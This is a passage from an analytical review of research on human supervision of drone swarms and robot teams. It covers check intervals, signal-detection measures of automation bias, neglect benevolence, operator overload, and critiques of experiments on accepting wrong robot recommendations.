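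The operator has to know r to use the formula, but learns about it mainly by finding failures. If the drones deteriorate during the afternoon, an operator who checks rarely will be slow to discover that more checks are needed. Some checks are worth making for what they teach about the failure rate, even when the formula alone would not call for them.

### Redundancy and shared failures

A swarm can make a single robot's failure less harmful. If one drone's camera fails but its neighbours pass over most of the same ground, the loss from the fault might fall from 100 units per hour to 10. The best interval between checks then rises from one hour to about 3.2 hours. An operator who adjusts correctly will check about a third as often as the supervisor of a single drone, which an observer might mistake for complacency.

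That saving depends on the drones failing independently. Suppose each drone that passes over the walker misses him one time in ten. If the misses are independent, three drones will all miss him only one time in a thousand. If they miss him because their shared software doesn't recognise a person under a foil blanket, the second and third passes add nothing, and all three will miss him one time in ten.

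The benchmark can include both kinds of failure by adding their contributions. In this example, camera faults still occur 0.1 times per hour and cause a loss of 10 units per hour. A software fault that affects every drone occurs only 0.01 times per hour, but causes a loss of 1,000 units per hour because it makes the whole search unreliable. The products rk are 1 and 10, which sum to 11, so the best interval is √(10/11) hours, or about 57 minutes. Redundancy had more than tripled the interval, but the rare shared fault brings it back to less than an hour.

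Shared faults also change what counts as a useful check. An operator who compares the drones with one another can find a broken camera, because its pictures differ from the others', but not a software fault that all the drones share. Finding that requires evidence that does not depend on the software. For example, a colleague could lie down at a known spot on the hillside to see whether a drone reports a person, and testing one drone would be enough. A log that recorded only how many drones the operator inspected would count this as one inspection, though it may be the most useful check made that afternoon.

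### When accepting a wrong recommendation is not bias

The same problem arises when the software recommends an action and the operator accepts or rejects it. An operator who accepts more wrong recommendations than a colleague might be worse at recognising them, or might be more willing to accept recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

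Let H be the proportion of right recommendations that the operator accepts and F the proportion of wrong ones. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 0.84 and 0.2 becomes about −0.84. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The first, read "d prime", measures how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion measures how much favourable evidence the operator needs before accepting. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the operator is inclined to accept.

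The following operators are invented. The last column counts both wrong recommendations accepted and right ones rejected, if 90 in 100 recommendations are right.

| Operator | H | F | d′ | Criterion | Mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 20 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.77 | −0.76 | 9 |
| Optimal if both mistakes cost the same | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.77 | −1.24 | 8 |
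| Neutral on half the cases, accepts the rest unseen | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 15 |

The lenient operator is more than twice as likely as the neutral one to accept a wrong recommendation, but is slightly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and makes fewer than half as many mistakes overall. Most recommendations are right, so the neutral operator makes far more mistakes by rejecting right ones than by accepting wrong ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation without checking would make only ten mistakes per 100, which is also fewer than the neutral operator makes.

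The best criterion is the natural logarithm of a product, divided by d′. The product is the odds that a recommendation is wrong multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a wrong one than to reject a right one. The odds here are 0.1/0.9, so if the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(1/9)/1.77, or about −1.24. An operator who adopts it will accept 64% of wrong recommendations. The lenient operator's criterion is −0.76, which is slightly too sceptical.

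The answer depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong recommendation is nine times worse than rejecting a right one, the multiplication gives 1, its logarithm is 0, and the neutral criterion is best. The lenient operator then accepts much too readily. A ratio of nine might be reasonable when the rescue service has only one team and the stream is two hours' walk away. The ratio should be far higher when the recommendation is to attack a target. An experimenter who doesn't tell participants how bad each error is, or at least make it plain from the task, cannot tell whether a given rate of acceptance is too high.

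A lenient criterion does not by itself show automation bias, because an operator can look at all the evidence and still accept the software's recommendation when in doubt. The operator in the table's last row judges half the recommendations as the neutral operator would and accepts the other half without opening the picture. This operator's criterion, −0.77, is almost the same as the lenient operator's, but d′ falls to 1.03. People who accept the machine's output instead of checking for themselves become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and d′ can show this even when the criterion matches that of a lenient operator who checks everything.

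But a low d′ can also come from blurred pictures or from someone who looks at them carefully and misreads them. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes a study designed to address this ambiguity. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent recommended routes, and the researchers used eye movements to help judge whether people who accepted a bad route had been complacent or had processed the information incorrectly. Eye-movement data matter most when participants see few wrong recommendations, because an estimate of F based on two or three cases is of little use.

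### Neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence

Both benchmarks assume that delay can only do harm. Research on operators of several independent robots has often assumed something similar by using neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore a robot before performance suffers. If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes, leaving it for 15 is not a lapse. The operator has to return to each robot before its time runs out.

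An operator should sometimes give a swarm time to stabilise before sending another command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for such cases. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) explains the mechanism with 40 simulated robots. When the operator sends a new heading, each robot interprets it with some error because its sense of direction is slightly off. Every two seconds it then replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours', until all the robots in contact move the same way. Each new command brings the errors back. If the disagreement halved every ten seconds, waiting 40 seconds would reduce it to a sixteenth of its starting level, but an operator who sent a correction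 every ten seconds would never get it below half.

Twenty-one participants used this swarm to search a simulated area for 40 targets. A target counted as found when at least six robots detected it at once. Participants could give the robots a heading and order them to keep a set distance from one another. They did the task once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be. In the table, connectivity measures how well the links between neighbours hold the swarm together.

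| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay made people wait between commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but it is indirect. People with the plain delay also found fewer targets, so seeing the swarm late hurt them more than waiting helped. The third condition gives better support, because participants with the predictive display sent about a third fewer commands than those without delay and found nearly as many targets. But no group received both up-to-date information and an instruction to wait, which would have been the direct test.

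Participants also handled the waiting differently. Some often ordered the robots to keep their distance, which held the swarm together and covered more ground but left it further from the intended heading. Others let the headings settle before giving that order. Both groups found about the same number of targets. Even with the delay, people often gave the order about distance before they could have seen whether the swarm had followed their last heading. An operator who gives many orders may therefore be checking the swarm no more than one who gives few.

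Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, later proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, whose state changes in proportion to its current value and the operator's input. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command, and argued that people have limited ability to estimate that moment and could use an automated aid. But Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate the best timing in a task where the swarm changes shape. They also found that displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement can improve performance.

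These results justify waiting before the next command, but not looking away, because watching a swarm does not disturb it. The operator may learn little from an early look, though. If 40 drones need 10 minutes to spread across a new part of the hillside, a gap in their pattern after three minutes may close by itself, and the operator can't yet tell whether anything is wrong. If the gap is still there after 15 minutes, it deserves attention.

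An operator who sends no commands for 15 minutes is hard to classify. One operator may be watching the drones settle and have decided not to interrupt them. Another may have checked their coverage twice and found nothing to correct. A third may have been reading messages without looking at the map. The command log is the same for all three, and so is the result of the search if the drones work properly. Only the third operator failed to check the drones, and that is an error only if a check was due.

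## What happens when one person supervises several robots?

Adding robots could overload or underload an operator, and either could lead the operator to check too little. In overload, the robots send more reports than one person has time to verify. In underload, they do so much of the work, and go wrong so rarely, that the operator's attention drifts. An overloaded operator needs fewer robots or fewer other duties, while an underloaded one may need more to do.

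Multi-robot teams are the closest well-studied case to swarms. Most experiments on them measured workload, trust or mission results, and few recorded whether the operators checked anything.

### How numbers fill an operator's time

Hussein and Abbass describe a model that treats the operator as a single server working through a queue of tasks. Suppose each drone sends a report every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs ten seconds to open the picture and judge it. Forty drones would send four reports a minute, which take 40 seconds to check, and sixty drones would take up the operator's whole minute.

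Delays become serious before that point. If reports arrive at random and checking times vary as the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is

10/(1 − u) seconds

where u is the share of the time that the operator is busy. That comes to 30 seconds with 40 drones and 100 seconds with 54.

With 80 drones, the operator could check at most three-quarters of the reports. Leaving the rest unchecked wouldn't be complacency, because nobody could check them all. To show that the operator of a large robot team was complacent, an investigator therefore has to know how much spare time the operator had.

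Commanding the robots as a group doesn't remove this limit. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes work in which the number of human instructions did not change significantly with swarm size, but the operator still has to check the reports.

### Bad routes for a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, examined whether people would catch a software agent's bad suggestions if it explained its reasoning. Participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a robotic ground vehicle and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. At each hazard the agent, RoboLeader, suggested a detour, and the participant had to accept it or keep to the original route.

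The evidence for overruling the agent came in text messages from a commander, such as a report that a hazard had cleared. Each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes and received 18 suggestions, of which 12 were right and six were wrong. They also watched camera feeds for hostile people and answered the commander's questions. Once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they decided, so they couldn't run out of time to decide, but they might already have missed or forgotten the relevant message.

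Two experiments each had 60 participants, with an average age of 21, and assigned 20 to each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the agent only recommended a detour. At the middle level, it also gave a reason, such as a potential bomb. At the highest level, it added how many hours ago it had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route only. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour, and the agent's explanations listed all the hazards and described how it had weighed them.

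| Average per participant | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Right suggestions refused, out of 12 | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on planned route only** | | | | |
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | | |
| No reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
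| Reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Reason and age of information | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The last two columns come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the group averages, not from Wright and colleagues. They are approximate because averages hide large differences between people. In the first experiment, for instance, six of the 20 participants who were shown no reason for the suggestions accepted all six wrong ones.

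Seeing a short reason clearly helped people in the first experiment. They accepted 19% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% when they saw no reason, and refused hardly any more of the right ones. The higher d′ means they became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

More explanation did not help further. When the agent also gave the age of its information, people accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail created ambiguity, which led people to defer to the agent. That is plausible, since a participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to work out what follows from it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of explanation from the effect of its kind, so a longer message that was easy to interpret might have done no harm.

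In the second experiment, the level of explanation made no significant difference. People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first, even when the agent gave no reasons. But those given no reasons also refused more than four times as many right suggestions as their counterparts in the first experiment, and their d′ was almost the same. They were less willing to accept the agent's suggestions, but scarcely better at judging them. They made slightly fewer correct decisions, 13.2 out of 18 compared with 14.1, although that difference was not statistically significant. Wright and colleagues call the drop in accepted wrong suggestions strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings can reduce complacency, but the increase in refused right suggestions makes that conclusion doubtful.

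These participants may instead have examined the evidence more carefully and still misjudged it, because weighing hazards on two routes is harder than considering one. They took about 11 seconds over each decision instead of eight. Wright and colleagues used eye tracking to estimate workload, so readers can't tell from the counts of accepted suggestions which participants had read the commander's messages.

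The trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to choosing the interface that best helped people catch bad suggestions. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most bad suggestions reported the lowest trust, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. Trust was 58.6 in the group that saw no reason and 61.6 in the group that also saw the age of the information, though only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was significant. The group with the highest trust accepted more than twice as many bad routes as the group with the lowest.

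The convoy had the same two robots throughout, and they travelled with the participant's own vehicle. The experiments therefore show how people treat one stream of advice about a small team while they have other work to do, but not what happens as the team grows.

### Checking recommendations for four and eight drones

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, varied the number of robots and recorded operators' checking directly. Twenty-eight people, some experienced drone operators, searched a simulated city for 20 tornado survivors and delivered supplies to them. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

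Participants set the drones' routes themselves, but the system also recommended flight paths in sets of two to four. Good recommendations led from a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them. Poor ones might lead out of the search area or through smoke that could damage the drone. The recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants that the quality would vary. Participants could click on a recommendation to see its path, but they could also accept or reject the whole set without looking.

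People looked before deciding in 81% of the 841 sets. They rejected 96 sets without looking and accepted 23 (less than 3% of the total) without looking. When they looked, they were much more likely to accept good recommendations than poor ones. Their responses and trust did not differ measurably between four drones and eight.

This is evidence against a general tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes, but the design encouraged checking. Checking a set took one click, and a participant who accepted a set without looking got one of its recommendations at random. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the workload was too low to make participants choose between checking and other tasks, and they plan to raise it in later work.

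Participants interacted less with each drone as the number of drones grew, about 8.6 times per mission when they had four and 5.4 times when they had eight. Total interactions per mission rose by only a quarter, from about 34 to 43. These counts include only commands, so they don't measure how often participants looked at a drone. Participants also found fewer survivors with eight drones, 83% compared with 91%, but the larger team had to cover nearly twice the area for the same 20 survivors, which made the search harder regardless of what the operator did.

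Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. They accepted sets without viewing them more often when their latest rating was high. This supports the expected link between trust and reliance, but only weakly, because it is based on 23 cases. Trust ratings did not correlate meaningfully with mission results.

### Taking over from a poor planner

An operator who distrusts the automation may be able to take control of a robot as well as reject the automation's advice. Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), analysed an experiment in which pairs of operators monitored 24 simulated rescue robots and marked victims who appeared on the robots' cameras. A path-planning program directed each robot unless an operator chose to steer it by hand.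 Each pair completed three 25-minute trials in the same buildings, with 34 victims in new positions each time.

Operators spent more time on manual control in later trials. In interviews, many complained that the planner sent robots back to places they had already searched and left other places unexplored. Gao and colleagues concluded that operators intervened more because they had lost trust in the planner. Practice could also explain the change, because by the third trial the operators knew the buildings and were used to steering.

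The researchers then sorted the 144 trials by how often the operators intervened and set aside seven unusual ones. Operators found significantly fewer victims in trials with little manual control than in those with a moderate or high amount. They did no better with a high amount than with a moderate one.

Gao and colleagues turned these findings into a computer model with two feedback loops:

- **Trust.** The operator compares the rate at which the robots are finding victims with the rate they expected. Trust moves gradually towards that ratio. As it falls, the operator takes manual control more often, which helps to find more victims.
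- **Overload.** Manual control adds to the operator's workload. Above 70% of capacity, each intervention becomes less useful.

In the model, the three groups differ only in their initial level of trust and the time that trust takes to adjust. Operators who rarely intervened start at 95% trust with an adjustment time of 90 minutes. The moderate group starts at 60% with 60 minutes, and the group that intervened most starts at 15% with 30 minutes. If trust approaches the planner's apparent capability exponentially, as such time constants usually imply, and that capability stays fixed, the most trusting operators close only 24% of the gap between the two during a 25-minute trial, while the least trusting close 57%. If the model is right, the first group rarely intervened because their trust started high and bad experience was slow to change it, which is close to the ordinary idea of complacency.

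The model's final totals of victims came within 2.3% of the averages for all three groups. But Gao and colleagues had chosen the trust values to fit the same data, and they acknowledge that fitting one data set does not validate a model. The model also matched the pattern of interventions over time much less closely, particularly for the group that rarely intervened.

The paper reports no questionnaire or other separate measure of trust. The researchers inferred trust from how often operators took control, with some support from the interviews, and then used it to explain that same behavior. Manual control predicted the number of victims found. An operator may have intervened rarely because they trusted the planner, found steering difficult or were busy marking victims. The model also gives the operator one level of trust for the whole team, so it can't show whether distrust of one robot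 spreads to the others.

An operator who rarely takes manual control may still be checking the robots carefully. The operator may see that a robot's path is wasteful but decide that taking over isn't worth the effort.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest teams in this literature come from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme held its field exercises at Army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the swarm commander of one of the teams that developed the technology.

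The commander selected a "play" for the robots to carry out and could make minor adjustments to it, but did not steer individual vehicles. Adams compares the job to a quarterback's in American football, according to Oregon State University. It is closer to commanding a swarm than the tasks in the other experiments here, though the robots included several types of ground and air vehicle.

Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and at the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors. An algorithm combined estimates of five components of workload into an overall figure. Adams and colleagues report that this figure often crossed the overload threshold, but that the commander still completed the missions. IEEE Spectrum reports overload during only 3% of one particularly challenging multi-day exercise. Both reports can be true if the episodes were short. In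 a two-hour mission, 3% is less than four minutes, which could consist of many brief peaks.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots on real-world missions. The exercises are good evidence that a trained commander can direct that many robots without being overwhelmed for long, but they don't show that the commander notices when robots fail. The paper's abstract and both news accounts mention workload, stress, fatigue and completed missions, but give no count of checks or missed failures. With 100 robots, a team can complete a mission even if several robots fail unnoticed.

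*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another system from the programme, has the same emphasis. One large field experiment tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. Testing command first is reasonable, but success would not show how well the operator supervises the vehicles after giving the commands.

### When the number of robots changes

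The number of robots can change during a mission as some break down, run out of power or join late, so an operator's workload may depend on how many there were a moment ago. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 people in two online studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones flying as a flock. Each drone was one of four colours, and one drone vanished in every clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

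Hunt and colleagues compared clips that had the same number of drones but followed clips with different numbers. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, people tended to rate their workload as equal or higher after a small decrease and equal or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues interpret the pattern after a decrease as workload that lingers from the harder clip, and they call the differences in the first study modest. People may also have kept each rating close to their previous one, which would produce both patterns without any lingering workload.

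Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy. People were less accurate after the number rose by eight or more, and more accurate after it fell by that much. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may therefore be less accurate for a while, even if they could normally manage that many.

These results concern how well people notice a missing drone when they know that one will vanish within seconds. Hunt and colleagues did not set out to test complacency, which concerns whether people keep looking when nothing has vanished for an hour. They also point out that software could often report a real failure automatically.

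### Overload or underload?

The evidence for overload is better, but it mostly shows that operators have less attention for each robot as the number of robots grows, not that they begin to accept bad recommendations. In Hartzler and colleagues' experiment, the drop in interactions per drone fits the queueing argument, but operators' checking of recommendations did not decline. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, people accepted nearly three times as many bad routes when they were given no reason for the recommendation as when they were given one. Neither their workload ratings nor the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the groups, so a lack of time probably did not cause the difference.

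Overload explains Gao and colleagues' results even less well. Operators who rarely intervened found the fewest victims, but they also reported less time pressure than those who intervened more. Too little involvement seems to describe their problem better than too much work. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because steering robots by hand also creates time pressure.

None of these experiments properly tested underload. The missions lasted 12 to 30 minutes, and participants had plenty to do. In the convoy task, a message arrived about every 30 seconds, and one suggestion in three was wrong. A person who supervises a reliable team in eight-hour shifts might see one fault a week. Hussein and Abbass's warning about very low workload may well apply there, but testing it would require an experiment with long, quiet periods and rare faults.

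In the convoy study, five of the 149 people Wright and colleagues recruited fell asleep during their sessions, which included about an hour and a half of training and two hours of missions. The researchers dismissed them and analysed only those who finished, so the published error rates leave out the people who had most completely stopped checking.

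## Do operators accept a swarm's mistaken reports and recommendations?

Operators accept some of a swarm's mistakes, and they accept a larger share of its wrong recommendations when the swarm is usually right. The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which a swarm advised people whether to collect the targets it had found. Two other experiments provide less direct evidence. In one, people watched recordings of drones that sometimes misread what they saw, and in the other, they sorted a swarm's pictures into casualties and decoys. Researchers disagree about whether a display that explains more helps people catch mistakes, but their experiments differ so much that both sides could be right.

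### Recommendations from a foraging swarm

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions, in which robots search an area for items and collect them. The swarm used its drones' sensor data to recommend whether to collect each potential target, and participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied the recommendations' reliability and compared each participant's behaviour across reliability levels.

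When the swarm was highly reliable, people accepted more of its right recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. A rise in total acceptances would have been much weaker evidence of reliance, because acceptances can rise even if operators ignore the swarm. An operator who judges every target alone and is right 80% of the time will agree with 56% of the recommendations from a swarm that is right 60% of the time, and with 74% if the swarm is right 90% of the time. But this operator would accept 80% of the right recommendations and reject 80% of the wrong ones in both cases. Both rates changed in the experiment, so the swarm's reliability evidently affected how people decided.

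This doesn't show that participants relied on the swarm too much, because an ideal operator in signal detection theory would change in the same direction. For example, suppose an operator has a d′ of 1.77 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the swarm's reliability rises from 60% to 90%, the operator should accept 98% of the right recommendations instead of 87%, and reject only 36% of the wrong ones instead of 74%. The operator would still accept fewer wrong recommendations, about six in every 100 recommendations instead of ten, because the swarm would make fewer mistakes. These figures are invented, and the paper's abstract gives only the direction of the real changes. Without knowing how large those changes were and how bad each kind of mistake was, nobody can tell whether participants became too lenient or adjusted sensibly.

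The swarm's reliability had no significant effect on response time. If people had stopped examining the evidence when the swarm was reliable, they should have answered faster, so this counts slightly against that explanation. But with only 32 people, a modest difference could go undetected, and people can look less carefully without answering faster.

#### Does trust cause the reliance?

The main aim of the experiment was to test whether reliability affects reliance through trust, a question on which earlier experiments had disagreed. Researchers test such an idea with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reliability into two parts:

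total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is the change in trust when reliability rises, and b is the change in reliance that goes with one more point of trust when reliability stays the same. Suppose higher reliability raises trust by 10 points and each point goes with 1.5 percentage points more acceptance. Trust then accounts for 15 percentage points of the rise in acceptance. If acceptance rose by 20 percentage points in total, the other 5 are the direct effect.

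Hussein and colleagues found that the part of the effect mediated by trust was significant. They conclude that trust can predict how much people rely on a swarm and is more than a by-product of the interaction. Their evidence for a link between trust and reliance is better than that of most swarm studies because they recorded acceptances and rejections as well as trust.

It is harder to show that trust causes operators to accept recommendations, because the experimenters controlled the swarm's reliability but not the participants' trust. A participant who sees the swarm recommend several worthless targets might give it a lower trust rating and start rejecting its advice, even if neither change caused the other. To separate the effect of trust from that of reliability, an experimenter could give two groups the same swarm but different accounts of its past record, then see whether the group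 with more trust accepted more recommendations.

#### Trust in a record and trust in a display

A second paper by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), also examined transparency, the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and with what confidence. Thirty-two participants performed swarm tasks under different levels of reliability and transparency. The researchers distinguished trust based on the swarm's reliability from trust based on its transparency.

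Both kinds of trust were associated with more reliance and shorter response times. People with more reliability-based trust rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations, but people with more transparency-based trust rejected more of them.

If reliance here means the share of recommendations that people accepted, then people with more transparency-based trust accepted more recommendations overall but fewer of the wrong ones. They must therefore have accepted more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This assumes that the two correlations apply to the same people, which separate correlations don't guarantee.

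The transparent display may have made people better judges, but the correlation could also exist because attentive people get more out of such a display and would catch more mistakes with any display. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary when people take part in a swarm's decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable. This is a sensible precaution because people rejected the fewest wrong recommendations when they had the most reason to trust the swarm's record.

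In this paper, higher trust was associated with faster responses, whereas in the mediation experiment, reliability had no significant effect on response speed. These findings are compatible because people's trust varies for many reasons besides reliability. For example, someone who trusts machines in general may respond quickly regardless of how well the swarm performs.

It is unclear from the abstracts whether the two papers describe the same participants. Both have 32 participants and the same three authors, and they appeared within three months of each other. Until someone shows that the samples are separate, it is safer to treat the papers as two analyses of one small sample than as a finding and its replication.

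### False sightings in recorded missions

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether people notice when a drone misinterprets what its camera shows. Although the title refers to swarms, they used a multi-robot team of four drones, each with its own colour, information box and video on the screen.

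The analysis covered responses from 78 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and from seven people who flew drones or worked on them. Each Mechanical Turk worker watched one of five recorded missions lasting about 90 seconds, and the drone experts watched all five in random order. Participants imagined they were emergency responders monitoring an aerial search. Whenever a drone changed its behaviour, the screen displayed an explanation, for example that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. The recording then froze, and participants described what was happening and answered questions about it.

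| Recorded mission | Mission status the workers reported correctly | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| One drone mistakes an object for a person | 23% | 66.0 |
| One drone correctly reports mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone finds a person and another wrongly reports mist, with short explanations | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| The same kinds of report, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| One drone correctly reports a mechanical failure and another a change of route | 49% | 74.0 |

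The workers understood least in the mission where a single drone reported a person who wasn't there. They also rated their workload lowest in that mission, so an employer who watched only for signs of strain would not have noticed the problem.

The 23% score combined answers about the surroundings, the drone's speed and altitude, and whether its action was justified, so it isn't the share of workers who rejected the sighting. A worker could recognise the mistake but miss the change in altitude, or the other way round. The experts' result is more direct, because it counts those who believed that there was a person in the scene, which was five of the seven. With so few experts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 29% to 96%, but the result shows that experience with drones didn't reliably prevent the error.

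The workers who believed the drone were not necessarily showing automation bias. About 81% of all the workers who saw the false sighting said they had examined the video or wanted to. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video also came from this mission. Many people apparently looked for evidence but couldn't interpret it. They would be like an operator in the hillside search who opens the picture, sees a grey blur and accepts the software's judgement. Whether that is an error depends on how often the software is right about grey blurs, which participants couldn't know after watching a single 90-second recording.

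#### Two reports at once

When two drones reported events at the same time and one was wrong, most workers said they had watched the video from at least one of them, but only about 20% said they had watched both. This is the study's best evidence that people leave some of a group's reports unchecked. It relies on the workers' memory, since the researchers did not use eye tracking.

A lack of time could explain much of it. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and 19 of the 22 such comments came from the three missions with two reports. One worker ignored the evidence about mist to make sure two drones with crossing paths were at different altitudes. That may have been the right choice, because a collision would have been worse than a drone that flew too slowly.

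The experts also seem to have prioritized the more important report. In the mission with short explanations where one drone correctly reported a person and the other falsely reported mist, all seven experts confirmed the person in the video, but only two noticed that the mist report was wrong. One expert said that weather alerts didn't seem very important. An operator with too little time to check every report should check those that matter most, so the five experts who missed the false mist report may have divided their attention well.

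The researchers discarded 31 of the 109 workers' responses as vague or irrelevant and three for other reasons, which would leave 75 people, not the 78 they report. Some of the discarded responses probably came from the least attentive workers, so the published figures may understate how often a distracted operator would miss a mistake.

### Did explanations make automation bias worse?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, but their experiment cannot show this because every mission included an explanation. To find out whether explanations made people more likely to believe a false sighting, they would have needed another group to see the same sighting without an explanation.

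The main evidence is the difference between 23% when a lone drone was wrong and 62.5% when one was right. But one of these missions involved a supposed person and the other mist, and different workers watched them. Recognising mist in a video may be easier than telling a person from an object on the ground. The gap would be expected if people tend to believe drones, but it doesn't show that explanations made the workers believe them more. The workers might have done just as badly if the drone had started following the object without giving a reason.

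The two missions with a real person and false mist come closer to a fair test, because one had short explanations and the other detailed. With short explanations, 64% of workers were aware of both events and understood what the drones were doing, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The researchers report no significance test for this difference. Even if all 78 workers had watched one of these two missions, 39 each, a gap of at least 16 points would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The actual groups must have been smaller on average, since the workers watched five missions between them.

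The comparison also measures awareness, which is the wrong measure for a claim about bias. In the mission with detailed explanations, 87% of workers showed awareness of the false mist report, but they could count as aware whether they believed it or rejected it. An explanation that made a false report more noticeable might therefore raise awareness while persuading more people to accept it.

Another difficulty is that the system gave a short explanation when a drone was highly confident and a detailed one when it was less sure, so length and confidence changed together. Participants who knew this might have read a long explanation as a warning, while others might have found the extra detail convincing.

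The study better supports the narrower conclusion that long explanations are hard to follow when several events happen at once. In an earlier exercise with 26 students, 83% couldn't understand or validate all the simultaneous events. The researchers therefore moved the essentials into a short message beside each drone on the map and added relevant video frames to the detailed explanation. Some workers later looked at those frames instead of the live video. This saves time, but if the software selects the frames it based its conclusion on, the operator may never see the evidence against that conclusion.

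### Pictures without a recommendation

Better evidence can reduce mistakes even when the swarm gives no explanation. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people recruited online to search a simulated park with a small swarm of drones. The drones sent low-resolution pictures of possible casualties, and participants had to mark each as a casualty or not. One group could also send a drone back for a sharper picture, though this caused a delay.

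The experimenters deliberately chose difficult pictures. In a preliminary test, nine people classified only 64% of them correctly. In the table, the number of decoys marked as casualties is the total number of mistakes minus the number of casualties dismissed.

| | Low-resolution pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
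| Decoys marked as casualties | 113 | 37 |
| Casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

Decoys made up 40% of the full set of pictures. If they also made up 40% of the pictures participants reached, participants accepted about 39% of decoys without access to the sharper pictures and 14% with access. On the same assumption, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 2.2, so the group with access was much better at recognising casualties.

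Abioye and colleagues emphasise that the number of casualties people identified didn't differ significantly between the groups, and that those with access to sharper pictures worked more slowly. The study's combined performance score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. This would make sense if there were enough rescuers to visit every possible casualty. But a single rescue team would lose a lot of time visiting the 76 extra decoys that the low-resolution group accepted, as the researchers acknowledge.

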